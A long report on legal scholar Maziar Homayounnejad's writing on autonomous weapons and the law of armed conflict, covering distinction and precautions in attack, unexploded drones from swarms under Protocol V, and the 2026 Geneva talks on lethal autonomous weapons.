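# Maziar Homayounnejad: legal scholar of autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

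## His career, his publications and the field he works in

Maziar Homayounnejad is a legal scholar who has written on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict. His traceable work dates mainly from 2017 and 2018, when he was a doctoral researcher at the Dickson Poon School of Law at King's College London. It consists of two working papers, a book with three co-authors and three posts on law blogs. Most of it concerns what existing rules and treaties require of armed forces that use weapons able to choose their own targets.

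Homayounnejad co-wrote *Drones and Other Unmanned Weapons Systems under International Law* (2018) with Casey-Maslen and other colleagues. The book covers the law on armed drones and also discusses fully autonomous weapons.

### Basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone falls outside this definition even if it navigates by itself, because a pilot still picks the target and decides to fire. The definition depends on who makes that last decision rather than on how sophisticated the machine is, so even a fairly simple machine can qualify. United Nations documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", as does Homayounnejad in the title of his 2017 working paper. Brill, the publisher of Casey-Maslen and colleagues, prefers "fully autonomous weapons systems",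 in which computer algorithms decide who or what to target and when to fire. This report treats both terms as names for the same kind of weapon.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight it. It binds each side regardless of which of them started the war. A separate body of law, the *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may resort to force at all. The law of armed conflict comes partly from treaties and partly from custom, meaning practice that states follow because they regard it as legally binding. The most important treaty here is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

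Targeting law is the part of the law of armed conflict that governs whom and what a force may attack and what care it must take. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I codifies distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities and military objectives. Under Article 57, on precautions in attack, those who plan or decide on a strike must verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where possible and call the strike off if it proves unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. These rules depend on someone judging the situation, but a person who activates an autonomous weapon may have to make that judgement before the target or the civilians near it come into view.

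Targeting law is only one of the constraints on a new weapon. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, also cover the duties to review the legality of weapons and to have legal advice available, and the frameworks for holding states and individuals responsible for violations. Even if a weapon passes its legal review before a state buys it, a commander may still use it unlawfully, for instance by sending it into a crowded market where it cannot tell fighters from civilians.

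States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States concluded the treaty in 1980, and 128 are now parties, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. It is a framework convention whose restrictions are in five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon, as Løvold explains in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Two of the protocols bear directly on Homayounnejad's work on drones: Amended Protocol II, on mines and booby-traps, and Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto.

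Within this framework, the Group of Governmental Experts discusses autonomous weapons. It first met on 13–17 November 2017, and Homayounnejad wrote about that meeting for Opinio Juris, a blog on international law. His publications so far as this shows date from the opening phase of these diplomatic talks, which are still under way.

### Doctoral research at King's

Two short biographies from 2018 describe Homayounnejad as a PhD student at the Dickson Poon School of Law. Opinio Juris ran the first on 19 March, above his post *Drone Swarming and the Explosive Remnants of War*. It gave his main research subject as how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and his second interest as arms control and non-proliferation. Brill supplied the second with the book in August and listed his primary interests as the law of armed conflict, particularly new weapon systems and targeting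 law.

The descriptions differ a little in emphasis, but both match what he published. His work on distinction and precautions deals with targeting law. His secondary interest in arms control appears in his post about the Geneva meeting and in his paper on drone swarms, which draws on treaties on mines, cluster munitions and unexploded ordnance.

Another biographical line, from the Duke University blog Lawfire, described Homayounnejad as a PhD student at King's College London when the blog published his guest essay *Precautions in (Autonomous) Attack*. Lawfire called the essay a brief synopsis of research done at King's and at South Texas College of Law in Houston, but gave him no title or post at the Texas school. King's is therefore the only affiliation these biographies give him.

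### Publications

His two longer solo pieces are working papers, which scholars circulate before, or instead of, publishing in a journal. Both appeared on SSRN, an online repository where academics in law and the social sciences post research. The Transnational Law Institute (TLI) at King's also published the paper on drone swarms. Transnational law broadly covers rules that govern conduct across national borders, including the law of armed conflict.

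In order of date, with the undated Lawfire essay last, his publications are:

- 2017: *Ensuring Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems Comply with International Humanitarian Law*. Working paper, SSRN.
- After the meeting of 13–17 November 2017: Homayounnejad on the first session of the expert group in Geneva. Blog post, Opinio Juris.
- By March 2018: *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Drone Swarming and the Explosive Remnants of War*. Working paper, Transnational Law Institute and SSRN.
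- 19 March 2018: *Drone Swarming and the Explosive Remnants of War*. Blog post, Opinio Juris.
- 16 August 2018: *Drones and Other Unmanned Weapons Systems under International Law*. Book contribution, as one of four authors, Brill Nijhoff.
- *Precautions in (Autonomous) Attack: Mere Rules, or a Legal Principle?* Blog post, Lawfire.

The blog posts are the easiest introduction to his work, but readers who want to test his reasoning need the longer texts that two of them summarise. The drone post condenses a paper of at least 65 pages, more than 40 of which are legal commentary on three treaties. The Lawfire essay condenses a larger piece of research.

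The book is the most formal and wide-ranging publication on the list. Its 256 pages, published in Brill Nijhoff's International Humanitarian Law Series, cover the manufacture, transfer and use of armed drones. Drone strikes had become a regular part of counterterrorism in a growing number of countries, and a single strike can raise questions under several bodies of law. One question is whether a state may use force on another's territory at all. If an armed conflict is under way, the law of armed conflict governs the strike; if not, the stricter rules on law enforcement may apply, under which police can kill only in narrow circumstances. Casey-Maslen and colleagues discuss these bodies of law in separate chapters, along with human rights law, international criminal law and the civil and criminal law of individual countries. They also discuss how the law applies to weapons that no human operator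 directs, which is Homayounnejad's specialism.

His co-authors' backgrounds were as much in practice as in academia. Stuart Casey-Maslen, an honorary professor at the University of Pretoria, specialises in the use of force and holds a master's degree in forensic ballistics and a doctorate in international humanitarian law. Hilary Stauffer had been deputy director of the human rights and counterterrorism team at Reprieve in the United Kingdom, where she worked on detention at Guantanamo Bay and on armed drones. Nathalie Weizmann had spent seven years as a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross. By 2018 Stauffer and Weizmann worked for the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid. Homayounnejad was the only doctoral student of the four. He is listed second, but the order is alphabetical and doesn't show how much he wrote.

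### The field since 2018

When these publications appeared, much of the discussion was about weapons that armed forces might one day use, but that has changed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack in which ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. They were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The claim that AI identified the targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who has direct knowledge of such systems but also a commercial interest in their reputation. Castellanos-Jankiewicz attributes three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to weapons of the same kind.

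Diplomacy has moved much more slowly. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva. Ziegler reports that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on weapons that kill without a human giving the final order to fire, and that the United States was among the states that opposed a mandate to negotiate one. According to Løvold, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority early in the week. Its supporters then conceded one phrase after another, hoping that Russia and the United States would agree to the text. "Protocol" became "instrument". Russia would not accept "negotiate", and by 3:30 on Saturday morning "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

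The remaining decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The work is to take two years, according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots tueurs* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the result as a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, called it disappointing. The wording supports the campaigners' view. States now have an instrument to draft, but nothing obliges them to make it binding, and any one of them can block a binding text.

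For now, existing law governs forces that use autonomous weapons, and the dispute is over how much that law permits. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), states seem to agree that neither treaties nor customary law prevents people from using autonomous functions to support or carry out parts of the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precautions require. It also seems widely agreed that this permission has limits, but where they lie is harder to determine.

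*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) offers a comparatively permissive answer. It argues that distinction regulates the use of weapons rather than the weapons themselves. The principle can restrict when, where and under what conditions a commander deploys an autonomous system, but it cannot support a blanket ban on systems that exist now or will exist soon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is much less confident in the existing rules, arguing that laws designed to govern human decisions fail to capture what AI-enabled weapons do. Many of these weapons are black boxes, whose users cannot see how they arrive at a result, and some adapt to their surroundings as they operate.

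The objection is strong, but existing law still applies. If a commander cannot foresee how a weapon will behave among civilians, the duty to take precautions counts against using it there, even without a new treaty. The general rules do not settle details such as how much a commander must know about a system before activating it, or what it means to verify a target that software has not yet picked. Homayounnejad's 2017 working paper and his Lawfire essay belong to this part of the debate, in which lawyers try to turn duties written for human attackers into requirements that a machine's designers and users could meet.

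## Distinction and precautions when a machine selects the target

Three of his works concern the rules on attack. The 2017 working paper addresses how to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international humanitarian law as a whole. His chapter in the book by Casey-Maslen and colleagues, "Ensuring fully autonomous weapons systems comply with the rule of distinction in attack", covers only the duty of distinction. In the Lawfire essay, Homayounnejad asked whether precautions are "mere rules, or a legal principle". The titles don't give his answers, so the arguments below come from the treaty, other lawyers and governments.

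There is little evidence of how far other scholars took up these works. The LAWS & War Crimes Project's *Bibliography* (2019), a working list by a research team at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, includes the book among its 55 entries on regulation, under "Casey-Maslen S and others". Neither the working paper nor the Lawfire essay appears there or among the 15 works on responsibility, though the compilers did not aim for completeness. Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations* includes the 2017 paper as a work that cites a Cambridge publication, so the listing does not show who read the paper.

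### What distinction requires

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I sets out the basic duty of distinction, and Articles 50 to 52 give the details. Article 50 defines civilians as people who belong neither to the armed forces nor to certain other groups of fighters, and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

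Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. There is a presumption here too, but it is narrower, covering objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

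While a soldier with a rifle applies these tests to a person or building in view, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon applies them to a description, such as the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle. The machine later searches for objects that match. Legal status often depends on facts the description leaves out. The same lorry may carry shells in the morning and flour in the afternoon. Article 41 of the protocol forbids attacking a soldier who surrenders, but he looks much like one who hasn't.

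The presumptions in cases of doubt also pose a problem for autonomous weapons. A person who is unsure can hold fire, but recognition software typically produces a score, and somebody has to decide before launch what score is high enough for a strike. The protocol does not specify a threshold. How the weapon applies the presumption of civilian status therefore depends partly on the threshold chosen, and a commander who does not know it cannot tell how the weapon will treat doubtful cases.

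### The duties in Article 57

A commander must meet most of the duties in Article 57 before the machine has found anything.

The article opens with a duty to take constant care, in all military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects. A commander must therefore continue to take care after launch, while the weapon searches, whether through supervision or through limits that hold without it.

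Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are not civilian (quoted in Breeze, 2023). Read literally, this duty looks impossible to meet, because nobody can verify an object that the machine has yet to find. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, offers a way to meet it. Military doctrine treats target selection as a process of several stages, in which operational, legal and other criteria progressively narrow a pool of candidates. People do much of that narrowing, so even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not fully automate the identification or selection of targets. On this view, a commander can do part of the verification early, by studying the area and checking how the recogniser performed in similar terrain, and leave the last part to the weapon's sensors. But the early verification goes out of date, so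 it becomes less useful the longer the weapon searches.

Planners must also choose means and methods of attack that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The first such choice is whether to use an autonomous weapon. If a piloted drone is available and could do the job with less danger to civilians, this duty favours using the drone. It can favour the autonomous weapon instead if that weapon carries a smaller warhead or identifies the target better.

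The duty to refrain from disproportionate attacks is harder to meet in advance. It may be lawful to destroy a radar in an empty field but not the same radar beside a full hospital. A commander who does not know which radar the weapon will find has to rule out an attack beside the hospital beforehand, for instance by excluding the area around it.

An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. If the radio link fails, the commander may never learn that a school bus has stopped next to the target. The commander can keep a reliable link, use a weapon that aborts when the scene changes, or keep the attack so short that the scene is unlikely to change. If the commander does none of these, the duty to cancel has little practical effect.

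The attacker must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. An attacker who doesn't know the exact time or place of a strike can only warn a whole district for a whole period, and such a warning may be too vague for people to act on. When several objectives would give a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that can be attacked with the least danger to civilians. A weapon that strikes the first match it finds doesn't compare targets, so the commander has to include an order of preference in its instructions or limit its reach to acceptable targets.

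Breeze notes that the standard of "all feasible precautions" is not absolute, although any autonomous weapon would have to meet it both before and during an attack. Commanders are also accountable for what they learn while using a weapon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) pairs the rules on attack with Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, which cover failure to act and the duties of commanders. An officer who sees a weapon misidentify targets on its first sorties and keeps launching it unchanged will struggle to argue that later mistakes were unforeseeable.

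### Rules or a principle

Homayounnejad's Lawfire title contrasts "mere rules" with "a legal principle". A rule imposes a duty only when its conditions are met. A principle can also guide interpretation in cases the rules don't cover.

Whether precautions are only rules or also rest on a principle matters most before there is any attack. Suppose an army trains a recogniser on pictures of desert roads in March and sends it over a town in September. Article 57's detailed duties fall on those who plan or decide on an attack, and in March there was no attack to plan. If precautions are only rules, the choice of training pictures probably falls outside the article, and other duties have to cover it, chiefly the legal review of new weapons. If there is a principle behind the rules, it can inform what "everything feasible" means in September, when the best chance to improve the recogniser has passed.

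The duty of constant care complicates this choice between rule and principle. A 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes it as a general principle that is binding on its own. The protocol uses the word "shall", and the post rejects the view that the opening paragraph of Article 57 has legal force only together with the paragraphs after it. It relies on a study group of the International Law Association, which concluded that the duty's generality "need not dilute its significance". If that is right, Article 57 contains both a principle and specific rules. The duty applies to military operations, a wider term than attacks, so it also covers the time a weapon spends searching without firing.

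One objection to relying heavily on a principle is that a principle broad enough to fill every gap could impose duties that states declined to accept when they negotiated qualifications such as "feasible" and "unless circumstances do not permit". Another is that it gives a commander less guidance, since a legal adviser can check whether anyone verified a target more easily than whether everyone took care. Using the principle to interpret the listed duties, including how much testing they require, is more defensible than using it to add new ones.

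### An illustration with numbers

A recogniser with a low error rate can still flag as many protected objects as military ones if protected objects are far more numerous. In a hypothetical example, which is not Homayounnejad's, an area contains 50 military objects and 950 protected ones. The recogniser flags 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 5% of the protected ones. Both 95% of 50 and 5% of 950 are 47.5, so half of the objects it flags are protected.

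A commander can change that result without changing the software. Suppose the commander confines the weapon to a depot and its surroundings, where there are 40 military objects and 60 protected ones. Limiting the attack to curfew hours then cuts the number of protected objects there to 20. Alternatively, the commander lets the weapon roam the original area but limits it to one distinctive type of target, of which there are 20. Assume that the narrower description reduces wrong flags to 0.5% of protected objects and that the weapon ignores the other 30 military objects.

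| Limits | Military objects sought | Protected objects | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Protected share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| Place | 40 | 60 | 38 | 3 | 7% |
| Place and time | 40 | 20 | 38 | 1 | 3% |
| Target type | 20 | 950 | 19 | 4.75 | 20% |

The first three rows use the same recogniser with the same error rates, so a commander can learn little from an accuracy figure alone about whether a particular launch would be lawful. The recogniser performs better only in the last row, where the military disadvantage is that more than half of the lawful targets drop out of the search.

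The improvement also depends on the facts staying as they were at launch. If 500 vehicles with evacuees drive past the depot while the weapon is searching, the number of protected objects there rises from 60 to 560. Wrong flags rise from 3 to 28, and the protected share of all flags rises from 7% to 42%. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack exists for this situation, but a weapon out of contact would carry on.

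A low percentage does not make an attack lawful either, because the duty of verification applies to each attack, not to an average. The one wrong flag in the third row might be an ambulance. The sums are also valid only if error rates measured in testing hold in combat, where the enemy has good reason to disguise its vehicles.

### Whether a person must make the judgement

The ICRC (2026) argues that the rules on attack presuppose human judgement about the specific context. In its view, people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful. They remain accountable for those decisions and cannot delegate them to a machine. But the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, so it is hard to see how the user could make the judgement that the law requires. The ICRC is especially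 concerned about systems whose functioning can change through machine learning after activation. If users cannot predict or explain what such a system will do, they lack control over its effects, and the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature.

Other lawyers accept that the duties fall on people but deny that a person must judge each target. They read Article 57 as requiring an attacker to take feasible precautions without specifying how much of the work a machine may do. If software can tell a tank from a tractor more reliably than a tired gunner, requiring the gunner to decide could put more civilians at risk. This view has a firm basis in the text, since the article never mentions human judgement. But some of the article's duties, above all weighing civilian harm against military advantage, require more than recognising objects, and software's success at telling tanks from tractors is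 no evidence that it can do that weighing.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) raises a different objection to the critics. He treats distinction as a limit on how forces use weapons, and argues that the critics misunderstand the principle and rely on inaccurate depictions of autonomous weapons. He accepts that these weapons raise legitimate legal and ethical worries, and wants the debate to concentrate on those instead of on "phantom concerns".

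The numerical example partly supports Wood, because the same recogniser gave very different results in different places. It also shows that the ICRC's second premise is a matter of degree. A user who confines a weapon to a military runway for ten minutes knows nearly everything that matters about the strike, while one who releases it over a province for a week knows very little. The ICRC's objection is therefore weak in the first case and strong in the second. But focusing on use does not answer every objection to a weapon. Article 51 prohibits attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and a system that kept changing in ways its users could not predict might fit that description wherever they used it.

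Most scholars have asked whether autonomous weapons can comply with the existing principles, or whether a weapons treaty should restrict them. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (2025), Martin considers that too few have examined why and how the law of armed conflict itself might need to change, and argues for regulation, with proportionality as the main case. The argument applies only partly to precautions. Verification has a reasonably clear aim, and better testing and tighter limits can bring a weapon closer to it. Proportionality has no agreed scale for comparing dead civilians with a destroyed radar, which makes it harder to engineer for and gives states more reason to specify who must make the comparison, and when.

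### The 2026 expert report and the November conference

Diplomats in Geneva have also been debating this question. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts, provided that armed forces may use these weapons only in line with distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for states not to make or acquire weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In August the ICRC (2026) urged governments to keep the elements of the draft report as a baseline, especially its description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system.

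The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair presented the report the following week, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to the chair, the report affirms that international humanitarian law applies and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with it. States are also to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and people must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This last requirement matters for precautions because a commander who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects can hardly minimise them.

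The chair called the outcome "monumental". Austria told the same meeting that it fell well below expectations, because a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes the report as heavily watered down.

States also read the agreed words differently. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript of the expert group's session, that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide its form, and saw no convincing case for further restrictions. The consensus therefore weakens one argument against requiring human judgement, that states had never acknowledged such a requirement, but it does not establish that a person must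 approve each target. Governments that reject such a rule could sign the report without changing their practice.

The experts recommended that the November review conference consider and endorse the elements they had agreed, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference chose further drafting over negotiations and left it to the experts to recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

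Part of the November dispute was about whether the existing duties are enough. Løvold reports that under one version of the mandate, the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". A later version referred to developing further rules "where appropriate". A text that only restated Article 57 would leave its gaps open, including who must be able to cancel an attack once the weapon is searching. To close them, states would have to agree on rules more specific than the 1977 wording, such as a maximum search time or a working link to a person who can call off the strike.

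## Drone swarms and unexploded munitions

Homayounnejad's paper on drone swarms concerns the danger that unexploded drones pose after an attack. In his March 2018 summary for Opinio Juris, he argued that swarms would leave many such drones behind. He thought existing treaties could partly address the problem if lawyers read one of them strictly and states borrowed technical standards from two others.

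Homayounnejad began with an attack on 5 January 2018, when 13 makeshift drones carrying explosives flew at a Russian air base and a nearby naval base. According to the Russian defence ministry, its forces shot down seven and intercepted the other six electronically. He called this the first known swarm attack on a real battlefield, but qualified the label because each drone seemed to operate independently, although they navigated by GPS and flew close together.

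For Homayounnejad, a true swarm needs both large numbers of drones and software that lets them cooperate. The drones might regroup by themselves after losses, or scatter to avoid detection and gather again just before they strike. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, also uses the word for multiple systems that cooperate. Cooperation matters to his legal argument because it requires sensors and data links, and his strict reading of the first treaty depends on that equipment.

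### Why he expected swarms to spread

Homayounnejad expected armed forces to find drone swarms irresistible, partly because of their price, and saw signs of a race between the United States and rivals such as China. He cited David Hambling's book *Swarm Troopers*, which argues that cheap parts from the mobile phone industry put small drones within reach of armed groups as well as states. For the $100 million price of one fighter jet, a state could buy 50,000 small drones at $2,000 each. A swarm can also keep operating after losing one or a few drones, whereas a single hit can destroy the jet.

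The other reason was Lanchester's square law, which he took from Paul Scharre's 2014 report *The Coming Swarm*. Under this law, doubling the number of units quadruples a force's combat power. Suppose forces A and B have equally good units, and each unit destroys enemy units at a rate *k*. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

A² − B² therefore stays constant throughout the fight. If A starts with 200 units and B with 100, the constant is 40,000 − 10,000 = 30,000. When B has nothing left, A still has √30,000, or about 173 units. A has lost about 27 units and destroyed 100. For B to fight A to a draw, each of its units would have to be four times as effective as each of A's.

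The law assumes that units aim at one enemy at a time and keep fighting until they are destroyed. An exploding drone attacks only once, and a jammer can disable many drones without aiming at each. The fourfold gain is therefore a poor estimate for these weapons, though having more drones clearly helps. The Observer Research Foundation's *A Plague On The Horizon* (2024) cites a 2012 master's thesis which found that eight drones were enough to overwhelm a naval destroyer and that four typically hit the ship.

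Drones have spread as he expected. Swissinfo, citing the Danish Institute for International Studies, reports that more than 65 non-state armed groups now have them. But making drones cooperate is much harder than owning them.

### The drones that do not get through

A swarm attack aims to saturate the defences so that a few "leakers" reach the target. The defenders shoot down many of the other drones, and any that fail to explode become explosive remnants of war. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker sends 1,000 drones and the defenders shoot down 900. If a fifth of those do not explode, 180 remain on the ground. At the same rates, a swarm of 2,000 would leave 360. Homayounnejad feared this kind of escalation, in which larger swarms lead to stronger defences and counter-swarms, which then lead to even larger swarms.

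The second danger he identified is that children may pick up small drones because they can look like toy aeroplanes, especially if they are brightly coloured. Existing law does little about an accidental resemblance. Amended Protocol II, reprinted in the United Nations' *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, prohibits booby-traps in the form of apparently harmless portable objects. But it defines a booby-trap as something designed or adapted to kill or injure that goes off unexpectedly when a person disturbs it. A drone built to hit a tank does not meet this definition just because it failed to explode and looks like a toy.

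### Reading Protocol V strictly

The treaty closest to the problem is Protocol V, the United Nations' *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War*. It covers clearance, record-keeping and prevention, but qualifies nearly every duty it imposes.

| Article | What it covers | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Whoever controls the land marks and clears it | After active hostilities, "as soon as feasible" |
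| 3 | A user of munitions who does not control the land helps with money, equipment or staff | "Where feasible" |
| 4 | Parties record and keep information on the munitions they use | "To the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable" |
| 4 | After active hostilities, they give it to whoever controls the land | As far as practicable, subject to "legitimate security interests" |
| 9 | States take measures to make munitions more reliable | States are only "encouraged" to do so |

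A voluntary technical annex suggests recording details such as the areas targeted, the type and approximate number of munitions, and the general location of any that probably failed to explode. It also recommends quality control and live-fire testing.

Homayounnejad worried that states acting in bad faith would use the qualifications to avoid their obligations. But he argued that lawyers could read the qualifications narrowly for swarms, because what is practicable depends partly on the equipment. A crew firing unguided shells has to note where it aimed and may never learn which shells failed to explode. The drones he had in mind would carry GPS, cameras or infrared sensors, a radio link and perhaps self-diagnostics. If a drone already transmits its position, its user can hardly claim that recording it is impracticable.

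This argument is convincing for the duty to record but less convincing for the duty to share. A flight record can reveal launch sites and tactics, so a more detailed record gives its owner a stronger security reason to withhold it. The duty to share also begins only after active hostilities end, and in a long war people may be farming the land well before then. A drone whose link is jammed may also come down some distance from its last reported position.

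Better records would not change who has to clear the unexploded munitions either. Under Article 3, that duty falls first on whoever controls the land, which may be the side the drones attacked.

### Borrowing from two other treaties

Homayounnejad accepted that some of the useful features would raise production costs, so the law might have to require them. He suggested "transplants" from two treaties that already set technical standards for other munitions.

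The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a weapon that contains fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. A self-deactivating munition becomes permanently unusable when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out.

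Article 4 of Amended Protocol II bans anti-personnel mines that do not meet the detectability standard in its Technical Annex. The articles that follow cover self-destruction and self-deactivation. Homayounnejad argued that the two treaties together gave a possible basis for requiring drones to be detectable and to carry integrated diagnostics, which he treated as a corollary of self-destruction and self-deactivation. The reasoning is plausible, since a drone needs some way to register a failure before it can destroy itself in response.

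The benefit of a self-destruct mechanism depends on whether it still works after the drone is hit. In the invented example, a mechanism that works 95% of the time would leave nine of the 180 unexploded drones. If the hit wrecks the mechanism in half of them, about 95 would remain. Self-deactivation may be more robust, because the battery runs down even in a damaged drone. But it helps only if the fuse cannot fire without power, and someone still has to remove the explosive.

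### Whether the treaties fit drones

Protocol V covers conventional munitions that contain explosives, except mines, booby-traps and certain similar devices. A one-way attack drone fits this description because the whole aircraft explodes at the target. The Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* compares such drones to cruise missiles and applies the same legal considerations to them. A drone that drops grenades and flies home is harder to classify as a munition, although the grenades are munitions.

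A drone shot down before its warhead armed should still count as unexploded ordnance, because the attacker had prepared it for use and launched it to explode. An attacker might object that unexploded ordnance is ordnance that "should have exploded but failed to do so", and that the drone did not fail in this sense. This objection is weak, because excluding the drone would also leave civilians exposed to the danger that the protocol exists to reduce.

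The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* applies to only some drone swarms. It covers munitions that release submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, so it excludes drones that take off one by one from the ground. It might cover a missile that released 50 one-kilogram drones, which would then not qualify for the convention's exemption because the drones would be too many and too light. The convention would then ban the missile for states bound by it, rather than require the drones to self-destruct. A separate provision covers bomblets released from dispensers on aircraft, but only if they are "not self-propelled", which excludes powered drones.

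Amended Protocol II is an even poorer match. A mine is a munition placed on or near the ground and designed to explode when a person or vehicle comes close or touches it. A drone flying at a radar is not a mine, though one that lands beside a road to wait for a lorry might be. The protocol's "other devices" category does not help, because it covers only devices placed by hand.

These gaps do not defeat the proposal, but they mean states would have to agree on a new rule for drones. The obvious forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decided in November 2026 to draft a text on autonomous weapons. Løvold describes the text as having "no settled legal status".

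Pollard proposed a different legal route in *Regulating armed drone swarms under international law* (2023), arguing that Additional Protocol I allows lawyers to treat a swarm as a bombardment, which would make many deployments among civilians unlawful. The argument concerns the attack itself, but fewer swarms over towns would also mean fewer unexploded drones in them. This approach needs no new treaty, though states that want to use swarms have a strong reason to reject the bombardment label.

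### Who is bound and who would pay

According to the United Nations' *Report on the 2025 Meeting of Experts of the High Contracting Parties* (2025), 99 of the 128 states in the parent convention are parties to Protocol V, including Russia and Ukraine. Parties must file annual reports, but the secretariat received only 59 for 2024, and 24 parties have never filed one.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not bind either side in the war in Ukraine. Mine Action Review (2025), which monitors clearance, called on Russia and Ukraine to join the convention and stop using cluster munitions immediately. States that have declined the convention's standards for cluster munitions are unlikely to accept similar ones for drones during a war.

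Reliability standards are harder to apply to armed groups than to states. Articles 3 and 4 of Protocol V apply to every "party to an armed conflict", but Article 9, on making munitions reliable, applies only to states. A group that builds drones from hobby parts also has no procurement office to receive technical standards from a government.

The force that buys the drones would pay for extra features, while much of the benefit would go to civilians who later live on the land. If self-destruction added a hypothetical $100 to Hambling's price of $2,000 per drone, $100 million would buy about 47,600 drones instead of 50,000. Under the square law, that 5% cut in numbers would reduce combat power by about 9%. A commander who believes in the square law therefore has a reason to refuse the feature, even though the duty to choose means that limit civilian harm is a reason to accept it. This supports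 Homayounnejad's view that states may need a legal requirement.

### Evidence from Ukraine

The first danger he described is now real. According to *Ukraine*, an overview by the United Nations Mine Action Service, attack drones now leave unstable unexploded ordnance that is sensitive to movement in areas where civilians live. Drones often come down or get entangled with their explosives intact, so police and emergency teams have had to develop special procedures for removing them and making them safe.

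The size of the danger is less clear, because the published totals combine drones with mines, shells and everything else. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Three times Kyiv’s area* (2026) reports that one demining service's work has covered more than 230,000 hectares and 260,000 explosive items. Katola's *Mines and unexploded munitions have harmed 1,688 civilians since Russia’s full-scale invasion* (2026) reports that farmers were the worst-hit occupation. These figures don't show how many of the items were drones, or whether children mistook any of them for toys.

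UNMAS gives an estimate of $34.6 billion over ten years for clearing all kinds of ordnance in Ukraine, but donors have provided only tens of millions of dollars a year. Foreign governments already fund part of the work, so when a drone without self-destruction has to be cleared, taxpayers in countries that didn't launch it pay some of the cost.

True swarms contributed much less to this than he expected. The Cipher Brief cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Ukraine has begun to deploy AI-run swarms, but *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes swarming as "not yet a fully mature class of technology". Drones that fly in large numbers without being true swarms can leave just as many remnants. Russia has sent masses of cheap Shahed drones at Ukrainian infrastructure, and the defenders shot down a high proportion of them.

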